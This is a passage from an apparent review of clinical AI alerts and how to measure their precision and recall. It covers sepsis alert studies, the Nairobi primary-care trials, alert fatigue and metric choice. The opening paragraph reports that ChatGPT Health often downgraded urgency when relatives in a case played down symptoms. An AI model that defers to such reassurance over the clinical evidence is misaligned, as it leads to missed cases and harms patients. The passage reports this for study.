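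A habit of agreeing would not always produce more positive labels. When family or friends in a case played down the symptoms, the odds that ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Ramaswamy and colleagues found that most of these changes were towards less urgent care. A clinical note that records a relative's or colleague's reassurance could have the same effect, so agreeing with the text could cause missed cases as easily as false alarms.

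## Live use: false alarms, clinicians' responses and harm to patients

In a working hospital, unlike in a test on past records, a false positive reaches a nurse or doctor, who may investigate it, dismiss it or treat the patient because of it. The effect on patients therefore depends on how staff respond as well as on the model's precision. Much of the evidence comes from alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that staff must treat quickly but can easily confuse with other illnesses.

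### Sepsis alerts before language models

Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a statistical model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and its AUC was only 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, precision was 12%, so staff would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model found only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays flagged.

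The second version of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients much better than the first, but most of its alerts are still false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. With the cutoff set to find 60% of cases, precision ranged from 13% to 26%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, specificity was 96%, but only 1.8% of the patients developed sepsis, so precision was 20%.

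Each health system had tuned the model to its own patients, and the cutoff that gave 60% recall was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could get very different recall and false-alarm rates. Scoring patients repeatedly also gives clinicians more alerts to handle. When every score above the cutoff was counted separately, only 2% to 4% came within the four hours before sepsis began, so Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts.

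### A language model that checks uncertain alerts

Language models can also remove false alarms. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues added a language model to a sepsis alert in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. They call the combined system COMPOSER-LLM.

The first stage, COMPOSER, is a neural network that uses vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. Every hour, it gives each patient a risk score for sepsis in the next four hours. When a patient's data look too unlike those it learned from, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. The next step depends on the score:

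- Above 0.75, the system raises an alert without consulting the language model.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, the language model reads the notes.
- Below 0.5, the system does nothing.

The language model is Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that runs inside the hospital's own secure system. It checks for one sign at a time, such as fever or low blood pressure, and does not decide whether the patient has sepsis. For each sign, the software gives Mixtral a question and the five passages from the notes that best match it, and Mixtral returns yes or no with a short justification. The software runs each question three times and takes the majority answer.

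A separate calculator then ranks 19 conditions, which are severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a condition D given the signs found in the notes is proportional to

P(D) × P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × ...

The ranking assumes that signs occur independently of one another in patients with the same disease. This assumption is false, since fever and a fast heart rate often occur together, but the ranking can still be useful even if the probabilities are wrong. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and Mixtral has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

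The researchers tested this on records from late 2023 and then on live data from May and June 2024. They also tested a simpler version that calculated only the likelihood of sepsis, without ranking other conditions.

| | COMPOSER alone | With sepsis likelihood only | With 19 conditions ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, past records | 72.9% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Precision, past records | 22.6% | 31.9% | 52.9% |
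| False alarms per patient-hour, past records | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.0087 |
| Recall, live data | 70.8% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Precision, live data | 25.1% | 36.3% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour, live data | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.0086 |

The live test covered 754 emergency visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis. COMPOSER alone and the full system each found about 98 of the 139, but the full system cut the number of patients wrongly flagged from about 294 to 71. Precision rose with no loss of recall, so the notes helped the system distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it, rather than just making the alert stricter. In a full 20-bed unit, the live rates correspond to about 16 false alarms a day for COMPOSER alone and four for the full system.

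Much of the benefit came from how the researchers used the language model. When they simply asked Mixtral whether a patient with an uncertain score had sepsis, the system's recall on past records was 34.4% and its precision 35.1%. The system raised about one flag per true case, so it was not over-predicting, but most of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

#### How far to trust the improvement

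The published precision is probably too high because of a lenient counting rule. The system raises an alert when sepsis is anywhere in the top five, but for patients without sepsis, the researchers counted a false positive only when it ranked first. A nurse would also have seen the alerts for patients in whom it ranked second to fifth. The rule can't affect the simpler version, which has no ranking, and that version's precision on live data was still 11 points higher than COMPOSER's. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the true improvement may be much smaller than the published figures.

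The recall figures omit missed cases in which a patient with sepsis never scored above 0.5, because the tests included only patients who had scored above that level at least once.

Two doctors who co-wrote the study reviewed 50 of the false positives and agreed that 31 of the patients (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. Shashikumar and colleagues argue that most of the wrongly flagged patients would have benefited from the alert. But for patients with uncertain scores, the system raises an alert only if Mixtral has found such a suspicion in the notes, so the 62% partly reflects how the system selects patients. If a doctor had already written down the suspicion, the alert may also have added little.

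The system ran silently, so staff never saw these alerts. The live test shows that the software can handle unfinished notes, but not how nurses would respond to the alerts or whether patients would do better.

#### The original alert in use

Nurses have, however, used the original COMPOSER. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the alerts began with 1,152 from the five months afterwards. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% forecast from the earlier data, a difference of 22 deaths.

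The evidence for this benefit is encouraging but not strong. Mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated effect comes from the forecast that deaths would have risen without them. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant improvement. Both hospitals used the alerts in the later period, so there was no comparison group from the same months.

### Graded alerts in Nairobi clinics

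GPT-4o has been in live use at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, through a tool called AI Consult. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. AI Consult checks the record for mistakes in the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment as the clinician fills it in. A flag marks a possible error by the clinician, so a false positive is a warning about care that was already adequate.

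An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The new version checks every visit but grades its alerts to limit interruptions:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger and opens a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

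The prompt defines each colour in words and gives examples, with no numerical cutoff between them. In early tests, too many red alerts fired because details were missing from the patient's history. The warnings were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much longer notes, so Penda relaxed the standard while keeping red alerts for missing vital signs. Engineers also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert set off another check, which could produce another red alert.

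Red alerts remained common. At the start of the study, in 45% of visits with clinicians who could see the alerts, the tool marked at least one part of the record red on its first check. This fell to 35% by the end, which suggests that clinicians had learned what triggered the alerts.

#### How often the alerts were right

Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. The next table gives the share of visits with an error, by the colour of the tool's last response on that part of the record. The table includes visits where the tool ran silently.

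| Part of the record | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Measured against these ratings, unresolved red alerts had a precision of 68% for treatment but only 29% for tests. Testing errors were just as common when the tool showed green, so a red alert for tests gave the clinician no useful information.

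The table doesn't cover alerts that clinicians resolved, which may have been more precise. The reference standard is also weak, because when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error at a rate only modestly better than chance (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

#### Fewer errors, but no clear change in outcomes

Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

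The raters saw only the written record, and the tool encourages clinicians to write more, so some of the apparent improvement in care may only reflect better notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians used the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

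A later trial made patients' outcomes its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients seen with the tool and 2.0% of those seen without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

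Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, so the benefit appears only after adjustment. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

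An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The 92% rated safe and appropriate is reassuring about the quality of the advice, but it is not the precision of the alerts, since safe advice can still be unnecessary. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. In one case, an alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect.

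### When clinicians ignore alerts

A nurse who dismisses every alert from a system with 12% precision will be right 88% of the time. Staff therefore learn from experience to dismiss alerts, including the correct ones, a pattern researchers call alert fatigue.

Clinicians may not act on even fairly good alerts. In the first month at Penda, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who couldn't see them. Fatigue was part of the reason, but the software was also slow and did not always display the alerts reliably. Penda fixed these faults, coached clinicians and showed each one how they ranked against colleagues. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

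In the later trial, clinicians still often disregarded sound advice. They followed the advice fully for 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts, partly for 57.3% and not at all for 23.2%. The expert panel considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified. Clinicians in these clinics failed to follow good advice much more often than they received bad advice.

During the first month of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

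Rewarding clinicians for resolving alerts is risky because they can clear a false alert by changing correct care. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinician whose ranking depends on red alerts has a reason to prescribe tablets instead.

Ignored alerts were much less of a problem in San Diego. COMPOSER raised about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses closed only about 6% without responding. For more than half, they replied that they would notify a doctor immediately. The low number of alerts probably helped, although the two settings differ in too many ways to be sure.

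Ignoring some alerts improves precision only if staff can tell which ones are wrong. In the earlier 10,000-note example, the model raised 475 correct flags and 1,900 false ones. If tired staff act on a random half, they treat about 238 true cases and 950 patients without the condition. Precision stays at 20%, but recall falls from 95% to 47.5%. If they instead read each chart and act on 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones, they treat 451 true cases and 380 patients without the condition, which raises precision to 54%.

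### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

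| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures combine suggestions that were too high with those that were too low, so they can't show whether people accept false alarms more readily than false reassurance. The AI was also imaginary, and the radiologists knew that no patient would be affected.

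There is less evidence about language models. In the work by Qazi and colleagues mentioned earlier, physicians frequently missed a model's errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports a sign of over-reliance, in a randomised study where a voice-based system offered diagnoses during the consultation.

In a trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. The classifier did no better than chance, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but doctors who ignored it completely would have produced the same result. An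 average over all patients could also hide what happened in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

The radiologists may have followed wrong advice more readily than the Nairobi clinicians followed good advice because following it took less effort. The radiologists only had to enter a rating, whereas resolving a red alert could mean asking more questions or changing a plan already explained to the patient. Trust probably matters too. If people rely more on a system that is usually right, raising its precision would reduce alert fatigue but make the remaining false positives more dangerous. None of these studies varied precision to test this.

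### How a false diagnosis stays in the record

A doctor may reject a false positive, but the words can stay in the chart, where another language model may later read them. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens when one does. They studied "diagnostic overcall", in which an AI system records a possible diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support and that a clinician would have left out. For example, a doctor may mention a cancer's return only because the patient keeps asking about it, and note that it is unlikely, but a model may then record it as a diagnosis under active consideration.

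The researchers used the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models existed. For each, they chose a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrote a passage from the notes without changing its meaning, to make a control version. It then added the chosen diagnosis to the same passage as a possibility that nobody had confirmed or ruled out. Another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, summarised the hospital stay from each version. The researchers counted the false diagnosis as carried forward if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the control summary.

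The model carried the added diagnosis forward in 24.6% of pairs when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant. Five other models carried forward between 5.8% and 31.2% of the related diagnoses, and between 2.5% and 23.9% of the unrelated ones. The two models whose ordinary summaries scored highest for accuracy also carried forward the most false diagnoses, so choosing a model that usually summarises more accurately may not prevent this error.

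In one sense, the models followed the prompt, which told them to write only from the notes and to preserve any uncertainty the notes expressed. They nearly always described the diagnosis as possible, and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of pairs. The error was already in the record, so a faithful summary repeated it. Standard measures of summary quality hardly changed, because one extra hedged diagnosis has little effect on a whole document's score.

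A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported and that most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers chose half of the 24 pairs from those where the diagnosis had reached the summary, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often unsupported diagnoses do so.

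The wording of the false diagnoses also mattered. When a different model wrote them, usually by adding only five or six words, Gemma-4-26B-A4B carried 10.2% of the related ones and 8.3% of the unrelated ones into its summaries. The experiment covered a single round of summarising. In a real hospital, the summary would become part of the record, and a later model asked whether the patient has the condition could treat that summary as further evidence.

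### What is known about harm

Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and severe diarrhoea, and their use encourages resistant bacteria. An unnecessary CT scan exposes a patient to radiation, and an unnecessary admission exposes them to hospital infections. None of the studies of live use described here measured how often patients whom a language model had wrongly flagged suffered such harm.

Precision does determine how many people are at risk. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the number of unnecessary treatments for each correct one is

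(1 − precision) / precision

COMPOSER's live precision of 25.1% means about 3.0 false alarms for every true one, and the 58.2% reported for COMPOSER-LLM means about 0.7. Suppose that every alarm leads to treatment and that one in 20 courses of treatment causes a significant side effect. For every 100 patients correctly treated, COMPOSER would lead to about 15 others being harmed by unnecessary treatment, and COMPOSER-LLM to about four. A real estimate would need the actual rate of side effects and the share of false alarms that lead to treatment, and the silent test could not measure either.

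The San Diego study of the original alert measured benefits only in patients with sepsis. If the alert's precision was close to the 23% to 25% found in later tests, roughly 180 of the 235 alerts each month were for patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the effects on these patients, including unnecessary antibiotics and their cost. The estimated fall in deaths could outweigh considerable harm, but nobody can calculate the net benefit without measuring that harm.

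Normand and colleagues cite estimates that preventable harm from medicines affects around 5% of patients and that more than a quarter of this harm is severe or life-threatening. These figures include every kind of medication error, so they do not show how much harm unnecessary treatment causes. The same paper cites a review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting and concluded that the consequences for patients remain unclear.

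The Nairobi trial comes closest to measuring whether a language model changes how often patients get unnecessary treatment. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 110 of 145 (76%) with the tool and 135 of 170 (79%) without it. The decision to give or withhold antibiotics was correct for 42% of these patients with the tool and 46% without it. The adjusted odds ratio for correct use with the tool was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), which is compatible with either a substantial improvement or a substantial worsening. There were 33 hospitalisations and deaths in the whole trial, and an independent review attributed none of them to the tool.

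Asking patients how they feel is unlikely to reveal overtreatment. In the earlier Nairobi study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. A patient given antibiotics for a cold may therefore report a good outcome even though the prescription was a mistake.

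## How precision and recall should be measured and reported

Overtreatment is hard to detect once a model is in use, so a hospital should find out beforehand how many false alarms to expect. Published tests often give a single summary figure instead, such as accuracy or F1. Each common figure leaves out something a doctor would want to know before acting on a flag.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

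When a condition is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how a classifier handles the patients who don't have it. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, give the example of a commercial tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans ordered for other reasons, with a recall of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of these patients have a clot, the tool is 95% accurate, but 63% of its flags are false alarms. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate.

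Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, improves on plain accuracy because a tool that never flags anyone scores only 50%. But the clot tool scores 94.5% whatever the prevalence, so a tool with a high score can still produce many false alarms.

Choosing a model by balanced accuracy also sets a trade-off between errors that nobody may have intended. The model with the highest balanced accuracy is the one with the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate. With n patients and a prevalence of p, that gap is

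recall − false-positive rate = (1/p) × [TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)]

The part in square brackets is net benefit with the treatment threshold set equal to the prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, balanced accuracy therefore gives 19 unnecessary treatments the same weight as one correct treatment, whereas on a balanced sample the ratio is one to one. The harm of a treatment doesn't depend on how rare the disease is, so there is no reason for this ratio to change with prevalence.

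### How F1 ranks tests

F1 falls when most flags are wrong, which is why many researchers prefer it to accuracy. Its weakness is that it combines precision and recall in a fixed way. Assel and Vickers scored their imaginary cancer tests with both F1 and net benefit, at a prevalence of 20% and a treatment threshold of 10%.

| Recall / specificity | Net benefit at 10% | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% / 47% | 0.151 | 0.48 |
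| 95% / 50% | 0.146 | 0.48 |
| 90% / 60% | 0.144 | 0.51 |
| 60% / 90% | 0.111 | 0.60 |

The test with the highest F1 misses 40% of cancers and has the lowest net benefit. Assel and Vickers describe the F1 ranking as the complete reverse of the right one, which is very nearly true, although the top two tests are practically tied on F1.

F1 goes wrong here because it has a built-in threshold unrelated to the treatment. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flags plus the number of cases. Suppose that a classifier flags one more patient, who has a probability q of being a true case. On average, the numerator grows by 2q and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises only if

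q > F1/2

Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. To maximise F1, a classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.6 should flag patients above a 30% risk, and one that can reach 0.9 should flag those above 45%. These cutoffs are the same whether the next step is a blood test or chemotherapy.

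A more general version, Fβ, lets the researcher give recall more weight by setting β above 1. Assel and Vickers found that this doesn't solve the problem. F2 ranks the test with 99% recall first but wrongly ranks the test with 90% recall above the one with 95%. F3 ranks all the tests correctly at a prevalence of 20%. When prevalence falls to 12.5%, F3 still ranks the test with 99% recall first, although its extra biopsies are no longer worth doing at a 10% threshold. A researcher would need to choose a new β for each prevalence, and could check that choice only by calculating net benefit.

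F1 also can't identify a test that nobody should use. Suppose that a cancer affects one person in 1,000, that a test for it has 80% recall and 90% specificity, and that doctors would do a biopsy at a 5% risk. The test's precision is about 0.8%, far below that 5% threshold, so the best policy is to do no biopsies. That policy has a net benefit of zero, while the test's net benefit is negative. But the F1 of doing no biopsies is zero or undefined, depending on the formula used, so the test always looks better on F1.

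F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. In the 10,000-note example, F1 is 0.33 for finding patients with the condition. If the task were to find patients without it, the same answers would give an F1 of 0.89.

Despite these faults, F1 has become common in medicine. Assel and Vickers found fewer than 100 papers in PubMed that mentioned an F score for 2013, and nearly 3,000 for 2023. A search for "F1 score" returned 13,531 records, compared with 88 for "F2 score". Few researchers therefore seem to adjust the weighting of precision and recall. A language model can have a respectable F1 even when it discriminates very weakly between classes. In 178 of the 240 test runs by Zhang and Beheshti, F1 was above 0.5 although balanced accuracy was no higher than 60%.

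### Areas under curves

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients, but not how it performs at the cutoff in use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* points out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. No patient would then reach a 10% threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes AUROC as the performance of an ideally calibrated version of the model, which may be much better than the version a hospital has.

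When a model answers only yes or no, its ROC curve has a single point between its two ends. If these points are joined with straight lines, the area under the curve equals the balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity. An "AUROC" calculated from yes-or-no answers therefore contains no information beyond those two measures.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision across all levels of recall. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so 0.40 is poor when 35% of patients have the condition and impressive when 1% do. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how the two areas differ. Place a cutoff at the score of each true case in turn, and write FPR for the false-positive rate there. Then

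AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / flag rate)

Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. A given false-positive rate counts 20 times as much when the cutoff flags 1% of patients as when it flags 20%. This weighting suits a team that has time to see only the highest-scoring patients, but not a search for a dangerous disease, where the important errors are true cases with low scores.

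AUPRC's weighting can also favour one group of patients over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly picked the change in the rankings that most improved either AUROC or AUPRC. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC mainly helped the higher-prevalence group and, in the more realistic of two simulations, made the ranking worse in the other. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences but showed the same tendency where prevalences differed more.

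### Rare conditions: the defence of F1 and precision-recall curves

Supporters of these measures argue that a model can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless in practice. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) used data with 471 negative recordings for every recording that showed the heart-rhythm disorder. At that ratio, a model with 95% recall and 80% specificity would have a precision of 1%. The study used average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, to choose between models because false positives among the highest scores lower it sharply.

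Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026) make a similar case for F1 in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, citing a study of screening for trisomy, a group of chromosome disorders, in which standard screening had high accuracy and AUROC but poor recall. Klontzas and colleagues recommend F1 over accuracy whenever fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* gives another example, in which models looked for the tumour marker HER2 on microscope slides. At the default cutoff, the models found only 7% to 8% of positive cases, despite a passable-looking AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74. Their AUPRC was 0.41 to 0.45, compared with about 0.21 for guessing.

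The defenders are right that AUROC alone does not show low precision, but in each of these examples an ordinary measure at the chosen cutoff shows the problem more directly. Recall of 7% is enough to reject the HER2 models at their default setting. An AUPRC of 0.45 would not have shown that recall was so low, because AUPRC averages over cutoffs that nobody is using. In the trisomy study, too, the poor recall showed the problem.

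*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* replies that the argument confuses how rare a disease is with how harmful a false alarm is relative to a missed case. That relative harm depends on the treatment, so a rare disease can have a low or a high treatment threshold. F1 and AUPRC also leave out true negatives, who in medicine are people spared an unnecessary treatment.

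Whether hospitals should use the clot-detection tool depends partly on how much harm its false positives cause, so precision and F1 alone can't settle the question. Klontzas and colleagues think that the tool's precision of 37% and F1 of 0.53 would have made it clear that hospitals should not use it. But if a radiologist checks every flag, finding one clot takes fewer than three checks on average, which may be time well spent. The decision also depends on how many of those clots radiologists would have found without the tool, which measures of the tool alone can't show.

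Another objection to precision-recall curves is statistical. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that they are imprecise when the sample is small and has few positives, which is when their supporters most want to use them. It also notes that AUROC and AUPRC rank two models the same way if one model's curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere, so the two measures can disagree only when the curves cross.

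*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both AUROC, for the overall ranking, and average precision, for the patients with the highest scores. Reporting both is a reasonable compromise while researchers are comparing models and have not yet decided how a hospital would use them. Once they have chosen a cutoff, precision at that cutoff is more informative than an average across cutoffs.

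### The recommended set

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), by Ben Van Calster and colleagues, is the published version of that reply and the most thorough guide to choosing a measure. It assesses 32 measures on two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities can't score better on average than the right ones. Second, it should either describe purely statistical performance or correctly account for the harm of each error. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

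Accuracy and F1, which are improper measures, can be worse for a model whose probabilities are more accurate. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. In a test on 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy and F1 at the recommended threshold of 10% got worse. The corrected estimates were higher, so more women passed the threshold, which raised recall and lowered precision. A researcher who relied on F1 would have kept the version that underestimated the risk of cancer.

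The guidance recommends reporting four things:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred
- net benefit over a range of thresholds, shown as a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition

It treats precision, recall and specificity as optional. That makes sense for a model that gives each patient a probability, because a doctor can then apply any threshold. A language model that answers only yes or no gives no probabilities, so a study of one can report little on this list beyond net benefit. The four counts are essential for such a model because they are the whole result. Precision should also be prominent, since a doctor can compare it directly with the treatment threshold.

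### Recomputing precision for a real clinic

A balanced test can still be useful to a clinic where few patients have the condition. To estimate precision for its own patients, the clinic needs the test's recall and specificity and the prevalence of the condition among those patients. The easiest method is to leave the true positives unchanged, multiply the false positives by the number of non-cases per case in the clinic, and recalculate precision.

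On the balanced sample of 10,000 visits used by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo's admission flags with the simplest prompt included 4,986 true positives and 3,778 false ones. That is a recall of almost 100% and a specificity of 24%. In the department as a whole, 23.8% of patients needed admission by the hospital's own standard, so there were 3.2 non-cases for every case. Multiplying 3,778 by 3.2 gives about 12,100 false positives, and 4,986 correct flags out of about 17,080 is a precision of 29%. The researchers' separate sample of 1,000 ordinary visits allows a check:

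| Question | Precision on balanced sample | Prevalence in department | Predicted precision | Observed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 57% | 23.8% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Scan | 62% | 63.0% | 73.9% | 74.9% |
| Antibiotics | 82% | 17.2% | 49.2% | 47.5% |

The predictions are all within two percentage points. Precision for scans is higher in the clinic than on the balanced sample because more than half of the clinic's patients had a scan.

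This was an easy test of the method because both samples came from the same department. The calculation assumes that patients with the condition look the same to the model in both places, and that patients without it also look the same in both places. Flores and colleagues call it label shift when the condition becomes more or less common but the findings it produces stay the same.

The assumption fails when the mix of patients changes. A test set may contain patients with advanced disease and healthy volunteers, while a clinic sees patients with early disease and people with similar symptoms from other causes. Recall and specificity would both be lower in the clinic. The notes can also differ. The formula, applied to the first hospital group's results, predicts a precision of about two-thirds for Goodman and colleagues' original prompt at Johns Hopkins. The observed precision was 40%, although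 faulty human labels may explain some of the gap.

Labels that record a decision, such as whether to admit a patient, need particular care. A disease such as pneumonia causes the findings in a note, whereas a doctor decides on admission because of those findings. If a hospital becomes stricter about admissions, borderline patients move from the positive group to the negative one. The model will probably still flag many of them, which would lower its specificity.

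The formula also fails for anyone who adjusts their answers to the prevalence, as the resident did. It predicts a precision of 47% for admission from the resident's answers on the balanced sample, but the observed precision was 66%.

Small samples also make estimates of precision unreliable, because a slight error in measured specificity changes precision a lot when cases are rare. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of the 200 non-cases in a test. Its specificity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. If the model has 95% recall and the clinic has 5% prevalence, that interval corresponds to a precision between 36% and 65%. Such a clinic should label a few hundred of its own consecutive notes before relying on the calculation.

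If the model provides probabilities, they need the same adjustment. Flores and colleagues give the formula, which is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition in the clinic / odds in the test sample)

If a model's probabilities are accurate on a balanced sample, a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic with 5% prevalence, the odds become 4 × 1/19, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. A doctor who treats only above 30% would be wrong to treat this patient, although the original score was above that threshold.

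### Getting a trade-off curve from a yes-or-no model

To see what trade-offs between precision and recall a yes-or-no model could offer besides its default, a researcher needs a score for each note. The best score is based on token probabilities, where the provider makes them available. The researcher can then trace the whole precision-recall curve by sorting the notes by this score and moving the cutoff down the list one note at a time.

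A researcher can ask the model to state a probability. This takes little effort, but the answers may bunch around a few round numbers, which leaves only a few usable cutoffs.

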